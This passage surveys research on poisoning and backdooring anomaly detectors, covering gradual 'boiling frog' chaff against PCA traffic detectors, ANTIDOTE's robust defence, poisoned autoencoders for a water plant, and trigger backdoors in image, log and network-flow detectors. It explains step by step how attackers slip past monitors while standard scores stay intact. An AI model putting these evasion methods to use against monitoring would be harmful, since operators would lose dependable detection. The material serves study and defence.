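In the first poisoning experiment, the attacker controlled all new data, and the detector discarded the point nearest to each new one. The window held 250 requests, and the radius gave a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on them. For one request from each of the 20 exploits, the researchers added poison until the detector accepted the request. This took roughly 5 to 88 replacements, equal to 2% to 35% of the window. The centre moved about half as fast as the average-out formula predicts, which Kloft and Laskov attribute to approximations in constructing the poison.

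Those approximations are needed because the best poison point is a position in a mathematical space, and there may be no string of bytes that corresponds to it. Kloft and Laskov therefore joined pieces of ordinary requests in suitable proportions. An attacker could put the result in the body of a request type that doesn't need one, where the server would ignore it, but such requests can be conspicuously long.

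Next, the researchers used 1,000 training requests to calculate what share of new data an attacker would need to control for each exploit. The exploits lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the boundary, so the attacker would need only 5.5% to 15.2%. Five exploits needed less than 10%, and the other fifteen needed between 13% and 15.2%. The paper's summary gives the range as 5% to 20%. Kloft and Laskov point out that even 5% of the traffic on a busy public website could be hard to produce. That share might be easier to produce on a quiet internal server.

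They checked the easiest and hardest exploits by simulation, using average-out:

| Exploit | Distance outside the boundary | Predicted share needed | Attack failed at | Attack succeeded at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin Overflow | 0.058r | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179r | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

The predictions were accurate for both. These are also the distances at which a growing memory would have made little difference.

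To choose a practical cap on the false-alarm rate, Kloft and Laskov mixed normal requests with poison aimed at the WebDAV exploit and recorded the highest rate over 10,000 updates and ten runs. They chose 0.5% because a lower cap could stop updating almost permanently and a higher one could let an attack through. The figure is rough because they estimated the rate from only 500 held-out requests, where 0.5% is between two and three false alarms. For real use, they suggest storing enough new data to estimate the rate reliably, perhaps 24 hours' worth, before the detector learns from it.

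The experiments are good evidence that the formulas describe this detector, but they used a small sample of one server's traffic, so they don't establish the required shares for other systems.

### Where the guarantees stop

The fixed radius is the most important simplification. Kloft and Laskov defend it by arguing that operators usually tune the threshold by hand after looking at false alarms. They also warn that if the detector learned its radius from the data, an attacker could poison the radius too. The attacker could then enlarge the sphere as well as move it. A larger sphere can include the target without excluding honest data, and it might even lower the false-alarm rate.

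The model also assumes that the average of honest data stays fixed throughout the attack, but operators retrain detectors because normal behaviour changes. If honest traffic drifts towards the target, the attacker needs to move the centre less than the formulas predict. Drift in any direction may also raise false alarms without an attack, and restoring an old version of the detector could make them worse. An attacker might also trigger the cap deliberately to stop the detector from adapting.

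The model otherwise assumes a strong attacker, who always knows the exact position of the centre and can place a point anywhere inside the sphere. The assumption about placement matters most when the detector uses a kernel, a function that measures similarity as if the data had first been mapped into another space. The formulas still hold in that space, where a sphere can correspond to a complicated region of the original data. But many points in that space match no real input, so the formulas overstate what an attacker can do.

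Some detectors learn more than the centre of the normal data. Principal component analysis (PCA), for example, learns the main directions in which the data varies. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, showed that an attacker can tilt those directions by poisoning network traffic.

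## Slow poisoning of detectors that keep retraining

The PCA detector that Nelson studied monitors an internet backbone, the high-capacity network that carries traffic between cities. Lakhina, Crovella and Diot proposed it in 2004 to find unusual surges in traffic, such as those caused by denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with more traffic than it can handle. The detector retrains every week, so an attacker can prepare for a flood by changing what the detector learns in the weeks before.

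### How the PCA detector works

Nelson's main experiments used traffic recorded in 2004 on Abilene, a US backbone with 12 sites where traffic enters and leaves. There are 144 routes between sites, counting those that enter and leave at the same site. The detector receives only the total traffic on each link, and most links carry several routes at once. This gives 54 link totals every five minutes, or 2,016 sets of totals a week.

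These totals tend to rise and fall together. PCA finds the direction in this 54-dimensional space along which the data varies most. It then finds the direction at right angles to the first that captures most of the remaining variance, and so on. Four directions capture most of the variance on Abilene, and the detector treats anything they can describe as normal. To score a new set of measurements x, it subtracts the training average, removes the part that lies along the four directions and squares the length of what is left:

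anomaly score = ‖(I − VVᵀ)(x − average)‖²,

where the columns of V are the four directions. A formula based on the leftovers in the training data sets the threshold.

A flood adds the same amount of traffic to every link on its route. All of this added traffic counts towards the anomaly score if its pattern is at right angles to the four directions, but the detector treats the flood as ordinary variation if one of the directions points along the route.

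Nelson calculated how much the leftover part grows for each unit of flood traffic. With clean training data, the median growth was above 1 for 99% of routes. Growth can exceed 1 because a flood adds traffic to several links at once. The exceptions were the two routes between Chicago and Los Angeles, where a large flood could pass unnoticed even without poisoning.

### How extra traffic hides a later flood

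The attacker controls the equipment at one site and can add traffic to a route, but can't remove or delay anyone else's. The researchers call this added traffic chaff. The chaff has to vary to turn one of the detector's learned directions, because a constant amount would only change the average, which the detector subtracts.

A simplified case shows why its timing matters. Suppose the detector keeps one direction, u, and the target route's pattern, t, is at right angles to it. Both have length 1. For each unit that ordinary traffic moves along u, the attacker moves the chaff by c units along t. The learned direction then becomes u + ct, and the anomaly score of a flood of size δ falls from δ² to

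δ² / (1 + c²).

With c = 3, the score is a tenth of what it was. Chaff that varied independently of the ordinary traffic would turn the direction only once its variance exceeded that of the ordinary traffic. Real routes share links and the real detector keeps four directions, so badly timed chaff still has some effect, but it is less efficient.

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) compared two schemes for adding chaff, or junk traffic, using Abilene data. One randomly added either a fixed amount or nothing. The other, "add more if bigger", added more chaff the further traffic on the attacker's own link rose above its average. In both, the attacker added chaff for a week, the detector trained on that week's data, and the flood came the following week. The second scheme raised the detector's miss rate on simulated floods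 more than the first.

Nelson's later account of the same kind of experiment also includes an attacker who knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic.

| Extra traffic on the affected links | What the attacker knows | Miss rate on floods | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4% | Rubinstein and colleagues |
| 4% | Traffic on their own link | About 8% | Rubinstein and colleagues |
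| 10% | Traffic on their own link | 24% | Rubinstein and colleagues |
| None | – | 3.67% | Nelson |
| 10% | Traffic on their own link | 28% | Nelson |
| 10% | All traffic, present and future | 38% | Nelson |

The two accounts differ slightly, but in both, a local attacker who adds 10% more traffic raises the miss rate six- to eightfold. Knowing everything about the network helps the attacker less than one might expect. Nelson's approximate solution for the all-knowing attacker adds chaff only to the links on the target route, much as the local attacker does. Rubinstein and colleagues also found that keeping more than four directions did not protect the detector.

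Nelson's tests simulated a flood on each route in each five-minute slot of the test week, for a total of 290,304 cases. The researchers chose the two weeks on which the detector missed the fewest floods when trained on clean data, so the detector was at its best. They simplified the tests by using one flood size for every route, even though a flood that is very large for a quiet route may be modest for a busy one.

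### Spreading the poison over several weeks

An attacker can avoid a sudden increase by starting with a little chaff and adding more each week. Researchers call this a boiling frog attack. Before each retraining, the detector discards any five-minute slot it flagged as anomalous, so the chaff has to get past the current detector before it can influence the next one.

Rubinstein and colleagues reported a 50% chance of evasion after three weeks in which traffic grew by 5% a week. Nelson tested several rates of growth:

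| Weekly growth | Miss rate on floods |
|---|---|
| 15% | Over 70% after three weeks |
| 5% | 50% after three weeks |
| 2% | Over 50% after ten weeks |

Reaching 50% in a single week took a traffic increase of about 18%. If the weekly increases compound, three weeks at 5% raise traffic by about 16% in total, which is nearly as much. By this arithmetic, gradual attacks mainly reduce how much traffic changes from one week to the next, whereas *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a short summary of this line of work, describes them as greatly reducing the volume of chaff.

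Small steps work because each retrained model becomes the standard for judging the next batch of data. Suppose a simple monitor rejects any week whose traffic is more than 8% above the week it last learned from. Weekly traffic of 100, 105, 110 and 116 passes every check, because each step is about 5%. A monitor that compared every week with the first would reject the third week, when traffic reached 110. The attack on the centroid detector exploited the same weakness, because each accepted point moved the boundary used to judge the next.

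In the PCA detector, the first week's chaff turns a learned direction slightly towards the target route. That direction then accounts for more of the second week's chaff, so the anomaly score is smaller and the attacker can add more. Nelson found that when chaff grew by 1%, 2% or 5% a week, the detector rejected only about 5% of it throughout. At 15% growth, the detector rejected a lot at first, but the rate fell to the same level after about a month because it had learned from enough chaff to accept most of the rest.

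These multi-week tests used simulated traffic whose statistical pattern never changed. The researchers had six months of real Abilene data, but the traffic changed so much that the PCA detector often performed poorly from one week to the next even without poisoning. Nelson argues that stable traffic is the best case for the detector, so an attack that works there probably works under realistic conditions too. That is reasonable, but the speed of the attack on a real network remains uncertain, because natural changes in traffic could undo some of the attacker's work or add to it. Those changes would also make the damage harder to recognise, because a high miss rate would not be unusual.

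### Which scores registered the damage

Nelson also plotted ROC curves for the poisoned detector. With 10% chaff, the average curve was much worse than with clean data, and with 20% it was close to that of random guessing. AUROC therefore fell from near 1 towards 0.5, which revealed the damage, at least when the evaluation included the attack that the poison was meant to conceal.

An operator's routine evaluation might not reveal this damage. Nelson poisoned each of the 144 routes in a separate trial and averaged the resulting curves, so the average included the damage to every trial's target route. An operator has a single detector, which an attacker may have poisoned on only one route. If the operator tests it with equal numbers of floods on all 144 routes, missing every flood on the target route adds at most 1/144, or 0.7 percentage points, to the overall miss rate. The total could be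 higher if the poison also hid floods on routes that share links with the target, but these experiments don't separate that effect from the damage on the target route itself.

Nelson notes that the detection and false-alarm rates both fell as the amount of chaff increased, so an operator who watched only false alarms would have seen what looked like an improvement. The size of this effect is uncertain because nobody had labelled the real anomalies in the Abilene data. The researchers therefore counted false alarms only in time slots where traffic was close to a smoothed forecast, which excludes the irregular but harmless traffic most likely to cause them.

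The operator might also notice the chaff itself. An attack that adds 30% to the traffic could raise the all-knowing attacker's success to 90%, but Nelson considers it likely to attract attention. The operator would then discover the attack from traffic volumes rather than from the detector's scores.

### ANTIDOTE, a more robust version

An attacker can easily distort ordinary PCA because it measures spread by variance, which gives extreme values a lot of weight. Nelson and colleagues' defence, ANTIDOTE, instead uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their median. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median absolute deviation is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.6. If the 5 becomes 100, the median absolute deviation is still 1, but the standard deviation rises to about 44. An attacker would need to control about half the data to push the median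 absolute deviation as far as they liked.

ANTIDOTE uses an existing algorithm called PCA-GRID to search for the direction with the largest median absolute deviation, because no simple formula gives that direction. The algorithm starts with a candidate direction, rotates it through a grid of angles towards each coordinate axis in turn and keeps the best result. It then repeats the search over a narrower range of angles. After finding one direction, it removes that direction from the data and looks for the next.

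ANTIDOTE replaces two other calculations that extreme values can distort. It centres the data on the point with the smallest total distance to all the training points, instead of on the average. It sets its threshold from the median and median absolute deviation of the training scores, assuming a distribution in which large values are more common than in a normal distribution. With PCA-GRID, the original threshold formula greatly underestimated the spread of the scores and would have caused too many false alarms.

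Without poisoning, ANTIDOTE's AUROC was only slightly lower than that of ordinary PCA. At 5% chaff it was already higher, and the gap widened with more chaff. At each level of "add more if bigger" chaff, ANTIDOTE missed about half as many floods as PCA. At 10% chaff, ANTIDOTE had the higher AUROC on most of the 144 routes, and on the routes where PCA was better, both detectors were close to perfect.

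ANTIDOTE also resisted gradual poisoning. After ten weeks in which the chaff grew by 2% a week, it missed fewer than 20% of floods, while ordinary PCA missed more than 50%. When the chaff grew by 5% or 15% a week, ANTIDOTE's miss rate peaked within a few weeks and then fell, because the detector rejected more and more of the chaff. Faster poisoning was therefore less effective in the long run against ANTIDOTE, but not against ordinary PCA.

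The defence's use of medians makes it weak against random chaff, which adds a fixed amount in roughly half the time slots. The data then splits into two groups of similar size, and the median doesn't identify which group is the original. Nelson found that random chaff worked about as well against ANTIDOTE as against ordinary PCA, although its effect was small compared with that of the better-informed attacks on ordinary PCA.

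The all-knowing attack was the least effective of the three against ANTIDOTE. This is only limited reassurance, because the researchers had designed the attack to defeat ordinary PCA. An attacker who knew that the operator used ANTIDOTE would look for a different attack. Nelson leaves open what the worst attack on ANTIDOTE would be.

### Poisoning the neural detectors of a water plant

Autoencoders learn more complicated patterns than PCA. *Can't Boil This Frog*, an early attempt to poison them gradually, concluded that they are hard to manipulate. Kravchik and colleagues then used much the same methods on data from the same SWaT testbed and succeeded far more often.

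The detector reconstructs short, overlapping sequences of sensor readings, and both studies tried two ways of getting it to accept a particular false signal.

The simpler one is interpolation. The attacker knows the normal signal and the false one, and proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a signal halfway between the current one and the target attack.
2. Test whether the detector would raise an alarm at it.
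3. If it would, try a smaller step. If not, feed in the signal, let the detector retrain and continue from there.
4. Stop when the detector accepts the target attack or the steps become too small to matter.

The second method, back-gradient optimisation, calculates which change to the poison would most reduce the detector's error on the target attack. The poison y affects that error L only through the weights w that the detector learns, so the chain rule gives

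∇L with respect to y = (∂w/∂y)ᵀ ∇L with respect to w.

The derivative ∂w/∂y is hard to compute because every training step contributes to it. The method therefore runs training backwards, undoing one weight update at a time and adding up the poison's influence at each step. This requires complete knowledge of the model and how it learns.

Overlapping sequences make both methods harder because each false reading appears in several of the sequences the detector checks and has to look plausible in all of them. The attacker therefore has to construct at least one full cycle of the signal, even if the eventual attack lasts only a small part of a cycle.

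In both studies, poisoning counted as successful only if it also caused no false alarms. If poisoning made the detector raise alarms on clean data, the algorithms added clean sequences until the alarms stopped. A real attacker could do the same by sending true readings for a while. The false-alarm rate is a poor warning sign of such an attack, because the attacker adjusts the poison to keep it unchanged.

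### Why the first study found so much resistance

Most of the ten recorded attacks in *Can't Boil This Frog* pushed a sensor far outside its normal range, so the researchers had to reduce them. In one, the false water level was 1.814 on a scale where the highest value in training was 1. Of the four reduced attacks that succeeded, three needed only one or two poisoned sequences. The fourth needed none, because the clean detector already accepted it at the chosen threshold of 0.2.

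Changes to the detector stopped even these four attacks. It had modelled only two sensors at a time, and adding two related ones stopped the three attacks that had needed poison. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 stopped the fourth. The paper concluded that plant operators should model more sensors together, and that detectors of physical processes may be harder to poison than image classifiers because physical laws limit which combinations of readings are plausible.

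Kravchik and colleagues dropped the three recorded attacks on pressure and flow sensors and kept the seven on water levels. They also switched to simulating each attack, because the public dataset contains the false readings but not the true ones the sensor would have sent at the same moment, and attempts to reconstruct the true readings were too imprecise. To simulate an attack, they applied the same kind of change to normal training data, where the true values were known. Each method had up to 300 iterations.

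| Sequence length (time steps) | Attacks that succeeded with interpolation | Attacks that succeeded with back-gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |

The interpolation attack succeeded in 25 of 28 cases and the back-gradient attack in 20. The successful attacks took between 1 and 39 poisoned sequences. Longer sequences usually required more poison. When the detector processed two time steps at a time, several attacks succeeded after just one poisoned sequence, so they hardly count as slow poisoning.

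The results contradict part of the first study's explanation. For two attacks on the same tank, the detector in *Can't Boil This Frog* resisted poisoning once it modelled four sensors, even when the attacks were reduced to a magnitude of 0.25. Kravchik and colleagues modelled the same four sensors, with the same threshold and sequence length, and needed only one or two poisoned sequences for each attack at a magnitude of 1.0. The two papers measure magnitude slightly differently, but the extra sensors were not enough by themselves to protect the detector.

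The change from recorded to simulated attacks probably explains much of the difference. In the first study, the algorithms had to start from an approximation of the normal signal and often had to reach values well outside anything the detector had seen. In the second, they started from the real normal signal. The studies also scaled the data and retrained the model differently, so the difference can't be attributed to one cause. The failure of two algorithms was weak evidence that the detector was resistant, since a better attack or starting point could still succeed.

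Poisoning a working plant could be harder than it was in the second study. The researchers changed recorded data, so the pumps and valves couldn't respond to the false readings during poisoning as they would in a plant. Many attacks on synthetic signals also required several times as much poison as original training data. Kravchik and colleagues found that, with unlimited time, the algorithms could make the detector accept almost any attack on these signals, but they pointed out that natural drift would make very slow poison ineffective and that operators would have longer to notice it.

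With the threshold at 0.2, the two attacks that change the water level gradually needed only one or two poisoned sequences. At 0.1, one of them succeeded only against the shortest sequences. The researchers could have lowered the threshold as far as 0.05 without causing any false alarms on the SWaT data, so an operator comparing false-alarm rates would have had no reason to choose a lower, safer threshold.

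Kravchik and colleagues measured the success of poisoning by the size of the attack that went undetected and the number of poisoned sequences it took. Neither measure shows whether the poisoned detector still caught other attacks. If it did, its F1 score on all 36 attacks in the dataset might have changed little, but the score would have dropped if the detector had become worse at catching many of them.

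### Slow change without an attacker

Retraining lets an attacker gradually shift a detector's standard of what is normal, but a detector with a fixed standard may still miss slow change. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) studied simulated walking robots whose sensor readings gradually became wrong. The experimenter added this drift after training, so it wasn't poisoning. Each robot had a world model, a neural network that predicts the next sensor readings from the current ones and the robot's action. The anomaly score came from the error in that prediction.

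Each run lasted 1,000 steps. The readings were correct for the first 300, which the detectors used as a fixed baseline, and then the velocity readings drifted. Hong measured the share of runs in which a detector raised an alarm. With steady drift, that share rose from almost none to almost all within a narrow range of drift rates. Below that range, the errors were too small to stand out from ordinary variation. For one robot, the false-alarm rate was between 12% and 44% with almost no drift, so many of the apparent detections for that robot were false alarms.

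One of the robots, which hops on a single leg, often fell before any detector responded. At one drift rate, it fell after an average of 25 steps with no alarm.

Hong also found that no detector detected drift that rose and fell in a regular wave, and concluded that prediction error contains no information about it. However, the comparison with steady drift is uneven, because at a setting of 0.01, steady drift grows to an offset of 7 by the end of a run, while the wave never exceeds 0.01. The strongest wave reached 0.5 and went undetected, even though the most sensitive detectors detected steady drift with a smaller final offset on three of the four robots. The result is therefore good evidence that the detectors miss the waves Hong tested, but not that they miss periodic drift of any size.

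A fixed baseline preserves its record of normal traffic, but an attack that grows slowly can change a baseline drawn from recent traffic. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) found that every detector's detection rate fell sharply, in two cases to nearly zero, when a campaign to copy a language model through many accounts grew slowly during the weeks used for calibration.

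## Hidden triggers that leave ordinary scores intact

Gradual poisoning makes a detector accept a particular anomaly, so testing the detector on that anomaly will reveal the damage. A backdoor is harder to test for because it depends on a trigger the attacker chooses, such as white squares in the corners of an image or an unusual combination of pump settings. The attacker trains the detector to treat this trigger as a sign of normality. The detector still catches anomalies without the trigger, but it accepts the same anomalies as normal once the attacker adds it.

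### Why a clean test cannot reveal a backdoor

*CatBack* (2025), a paper on backdoors in models of tabular data, defines a backdoor for classifiers. A function T adds the trigger to an input, and the model then outputs the class that the attacker chose, whatever the input was. For an anomaly detector, that class is "normal". If s(x) is the anomaly score of an input x and τ is the threshold, the attacker wants

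s(x) > τ and s(T(x)) ≤ τ

for as many anomalies x as possible. The attack success rate is the share of test anomalies that the detector accepts once they carry the trigger:

attack success rate = (anomalies with s(T(x)) ≤ τ) / (all anomalies tested).

Both conditions matter. Dahme's white square wasn't working as a trigger, because the network missed trucks without it too.

If no item in the evaluation set carries the trigger, a detector with a backdoor can give every item in the set the same anomaly score as a clean detector would. AUROC, F1 and the false-alarm rate will then be identical for both. A larger evaluation set doesn't help unless some of the new items carry the trigger. Keeping the set private stops the attacker from tampering with it, but the set will still lack the trigger.

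Testing for a backdoor therefore requires both the usual score and the attack success rate. The attack success rate needs a baseline, because adding the trigger may cause even a clean detector to accept more anomalies as normal. Suppose the invented water-plant monitor from earlier has an F1 of 0.70 with or without a backdoor. If the backdoored version accepts 194 of the 200 attack readings when they carry the trigger, the attack success rate is 97%. If the clean version accepts 50 of the same triggered readings, or 25%, poisoning accounts for a rise of 72 percentage points.

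Researchers can calculate this because they chose the trigger. An operator who doesn't know it can calculate only the usual score.

### BadSAD, an attack on image detectors

In *BadSAD*, Cheng, Xu and Yuan (2024) built a backdoor into Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection (DeepSAD), a detector that learns from many unlabelled images and a smaller number labelled normal or abnormal. DeepSAD uses a neural network to convert each image into a point in a space of learned features, and takes the average position of the labelled normal images as the centre. Training pulls unlabelled and labelled normal images towards the centre and pushes labelled anomalies away from it. An image's anomaly score is its squared distance from the centre, so DeepSAD works like a centroid detector that measures distance in a learned space.

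The attack starts by putting white squares in the four corners of some normal images. These images keep their correct label, "normal", so checking the labels would reveal no error. But the network may not learn much about the squares from this alone, because the rest of each image already looks normal. DeepSAD also puts no limit on how far it pushes anomalies from the centre, so an anomaly that the squares pull inwards may still be outside the boundary.

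Cheng and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker is a company hired to train the model and can change the training objective. They add two terms to it:

- The alignment term compares directions in the feature space using cosine similarity, which is 1 for points in the same direction and −1 for points in opposite directions. It equals max{cos(normal, anomaly) − cos(normal, poisoned) + margin, 0}. Training reduces it by making poisoned images more similar to normal images than anomalies are.
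- The concentration term pulls the poisoned images into one tight cluster and the labelled anomalies into another. The first cluster strengthens the pattern that the network associates with the squares, and the second prevents stray anomalies from ending up inside the boundary.

After this training, an ordinary anomaly is outside the boundary, but adding the squares moves it inside. Plots of the feature space for handwritten digits show that both the alignment and concentration terms are needed. With neither term, triggered anomalies stayed among the other anomalies. Alignment alone moved them towards the centre but scattered the normal images, and concentration alone left the triggered anomalies in a separate cluster.

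The researchers tested the attack on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). In each dataset, they treated each of the ten classes in turn as normal and the other nine as anomalies. The table gives percentages averaged over the ten classes, with AUC (the paper's measure of ordinary performance) before the slash and the attack success rate after it.

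| Dataset | Clean detector | Triggers on normal images, ordinary training | Triggers on anomalies labelled normal, ordinary training | BadSAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.6 / 0.0 | 98.0 / 4.3 | 98.5 / 84.8 | 96.2 / 97.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.1 / 2.3 | 93.4 / 18.5 | 94.2 / 80.1 | 91.0 / 92.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.4 / 26.6 | 77.7 / 54.6 | 72.4 / 71.0 | 67.5 / 86.7 |

BadSAD had the highest attack success rate on all three datasets, but it sometimes lowered the ordinary score. On CIFAR-10, AUC fell by 10 percentage points, which an operator with a clean baseline would probably notice. It fell by about 3 points on Fashion-MNIST and 1.4 on MNIST. The paper doesn't report how much AUC varies between clean training runs, so it's unclear whether those drops exceed ordinary variation.

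The fourth column has the better examples of hidden damage. It covers BadNets, a comparison method that adds triggers to anomalies and labels them normal, without changing how the model trains. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, BadNets raised the attack success rate to at least 80% with no drop in AUC. An attacker with access to the data could therefore do most of the damage without running the training, if they could also supply false labels. Cheng and colleagues conclude that poisoning with correctly labelled images is not enough by itself. That fits the MNIST results, but on CIFAR-10 such poisoning doubled the attack success rate while AUC barely changed.

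### Why moving the threshold did not help

Triggered anomalies might still be slightly further from the centre than normal images, in which case a lower threshold would catch them. Cheng and colleagues tested this by multiplying the threshold by values from 0 to 2.

| Dataset | Multiples of the threshold with the best AUC | AUC in that range | Attack success rate in that range |
|---|---|---|---|
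| MNIST | 0.3 to 1.1 | Above 96% | Above 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 to 1.1 | Above 66% | Above 70% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.5 to 1.9 | Above 90% | Above 93% |

The attack worked at every threshold where the detector performed well. Training had moved triggered anomalies to roughly the same distance from the centre as normal images, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also flag many normal images.

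However, a true AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. The researchers may have calculated AUC from the alarm decisions instead of the anomaly scores, which would make it the average of recall and one minus the false-alarm rate. If they did the same for the main results, those results describe performance at only one threshold, and the true AUROC could have changed by a different amount.

They also tested how exact the trigger had to be. With only the lower-right square, the attack success rate on MNIST ranged from 1.2% to 98.6%, depending on which digit was normal. With a square in a different position, the rate was below 3% for nine of the ten digits. An operator who tried a few plausible patterns could easily miss the one that works.

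### Backdoors in detectors that read logs

In *Backdoor Attack against One-Class Sequential Anomaly Detection Models*, Cheng and Yuan (2024) attack detectors that learn only from normal sequences of log entries. They assume the attacker is an outside company that controls both the training data and the training process, which gives it much more power than an attacker who can only add records to a training stream. The customer checks the finished model on a private validation set that the company can't see.

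The sequences came from the logs of two supercomputers, BlueGene/L (BGL) and Thunderbird, and each contained 40 entries. The attack works as follows:

1. Choose 50 normal sequences, and mark six positions in each as placeholders.
2. Make 200 copies of each sequence with different normal entries in the placeholders. The resulting 10,000 sequences make up a tenth of the training data.
3. Train the detector to place these copies close to the centre of the normal data and to represent each copy much like its original.
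4. After deployment, put up to six abnormal entries in the placeholders.

The trigger is the set of 34 entries that stay the same. The training data pairs them with so many different entries in the gaps that the detector learns to give the gaps little weight. No training sequence contains an abnormal entry, so searching the training data for known anomalies would find nothing.

Cheng and Yuan tested two detectors that measure distance from a centre. Deep SVDD uses whole sequences, and OC4Seq also uses shorter stretches within them. The table shows percentages, with clean results before the slash and backdoored results after it.

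| Detector and log | F1 on ordinary test data | Attack success, 1 abnormal entry | Attack success, 3 entries | Attack success, 6 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD, BGL | 93.9 / 95.2 | 98.5 / 98.6 | 96.7 / 98.0 | 40.9 / 87.0 |
| Deep SVDD, Thunderbird | 95.5 / 95.6 | 99.9 / 100 | 86.5 / 99.9 | 14.2 / 87.0 |
| OC4Seq, BGL | 92.9 / 96.0 | 100 / 100 | 98.0 / 99.8 | 32.7 / 82.4 |
| OC4Seq, Thunderbird | 82.6 / 79.7 | 80.2 / 94.7 | 5.1 / 84.6 | 0.0 / 11.5 |

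With one abnormal entry, the attack success rate is nearly 100% in three of the four cases, but the clean detectors miss almost as many anomalies. For OC4Seq on BGL with five abnormal entries, Cheng and Yuan report an attack success rate of 95% for the backdoored model and 98% for the clean one, so the backdoor hid no additional anomalies.

Deep SVDD on Thunderbird is the clearest case of hidden damage. With six abnormal entries, the miss rate rose from 14% to 87%, while F1 changed by only 0.1 percentage points. OC4Seq on the same log is a less clear case. Its F1 fell by only about 3 points because a rise in precision from 82.5% to 91.5% partly offset a fall in recall from 82.8% to 70.6%. An operator who checked recall separately would have had a much stronger warning.

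The test sequences came from the same 50 originals used in training. To repeat the result in practice, an attacker would have to make the system log those 34 entries in the right positions around the evidence of the attack. This would be hard, and the experiments don't show how often an attacker could do it.

### When the attacker can only add data

An attack on a water network comes closer to poisoning a training stream. *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Walita, Erba and colleagues, 2023) poisons an autoencoder trained on supposedly normal data. The attacker can insert records into the training set and doesn't need to change the training process. Unlike Kravchik and colleagues' poisoning, this method doesn't require predicting the readings a later attack will produce.

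The trigger is a combination of on and off states for twelve pumps and valves. Of the 4,096 possible combinations, 4,008 never occurred in the training data. The attacker writes one of these into normal training records without changing the sensor readings, and the detector learns to accept it. During a later attack, the attacker reports the same combination, aiming for the detector to accept it regardless of the sensor readings.

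In the most effective version, the researchers chose the combination using an existing method for evading detectors. Average recall across 14 attacks was 0.19 with the trigger, compared with 0.58 for a clean detector on the same attacks without it. The clean detector wasn't tested on the triggered attacks, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of poisoning from that of the trigger itself. The attack's best results also depended on chance. In one test of this version, recall fell to 0.303 in the best case but ranged from 0.443 to 0.552 when the researchers repeated the training with ten random seeds.

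On ordinary test data, the same version changed the scores by very different amounts:

| Score | Clean detector | Backdoored detector |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.936 | 0.919 |
| Precision | 0.896 | 0.905 |
| Recall | 0.597 | 0.465 |
| F1 | 0.714 | 0.607 |

Walita and colleagues consider these changes acceptable for a backdoor because accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. But F1 fell by more than ten points, so an operator who knew the detector's usual F1 would have good reason to investigate. Precision and recall together imply that false alarms fell by about 30%, which would look like an improvement.

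*PCAP-Backdoor* (2025) tested an attacker with similarly limited access, who added triggers to the normal network traffic of one connected device. The resulting model still separated normal traffic from attacks when there was no trigger, but it misclassified attack traffic that carried one. One compromised device may therefore be enough to plant a backdoor.

Much of the later work concerns classifiers trained on labelled examples of both normal and abnormal data. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) reports a high F1 on clean data and a low F1 on triggered data, averaged over poisoning rates from 10% to 40%. *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS* (2026) uses a poisoning rate of 20% in most of its experiments on network traffic. An attacker who can only contribute to a shared data stream would struggle to supply that much poisoned data.

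### One record in 100,000

Some backdoors need far less poisoned data. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) report that an attacker can plant an effective backdoor by altering 0.001% of the training data. Their model is a supervised classifier trained on labelled attacks as well as normal traffic, so the result doesn't carry over directly to detectors that learn from normal data alone.

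The researchers used CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset of network flows. Each flow summarizes one connection using more than 80 features, including duration, packet rates and the gaps between packets. The classifier is a neural network with five hidden layers. The backdoor is meant to make it classify four kinds of attack as benign: botnet traffic, brute-force password guessing, denial of service and distributed denial of service.

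The trigger is a change to one or two features. Timing features, such as the total time between packets in one direction, worked best. Their average success across the four kinds of attack was nearly perfect at very low poisoning rates. Packet-rate features needed more poison when used alone, but combining two of them brought average success close to 100% even at the lowest poisoning rates.

The only table of attack success by poisoning rate covers brute-force attacks. Success was 28% with 0.001% of the data poisoned, 79% with 0.002% and 100% with 0.005%. The headline poisoning rate of 0.001% is therefore enough for some triggers and attacks, but not all.

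The paper doesn't give the size of its training set, so the exact number of records in 0.001% of it is unknown. *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS* used a version of the dataset with 1,048,576 records. If Spelter and colleagues applied their 80/20 split to that version, 0.001% of the training data would be about eight poisoned records, and 0.005% would be about 42.

Spelter and colleagues plot the clean-data accuracy of the models with two-feature triggers and report it as about 0.97. They also state that single-feature poisoning causes no observable drop in standard scores, but they give a detailed confusion matrix only for the clean model and no table of precision, recall or F1 for the poisoned models. So few altered records would probably leave those scores almost unchanged, but readers can't check this from the published figures.

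To backdoor a supervised detector, an attacker usually has to add the trigger to attack records and relabel them as benign. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) suggests that an attacker could upload a poisoned dataset to a public platform such as Kaggle, or bribe a company that labels data. A few false labels among hundreds of thousands would be hard to find by hand.

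### Comparing a suspect model with a trusted one

Spelter and colleagues also propose a way to look for the trigger after training. For each feature, they search for the smallest change that makes the model label as benign at least a chosen share of attack samples, such as 80%. They try adding an amount to the feature, replacing it with a fixed value, and copying values from benign traffic.

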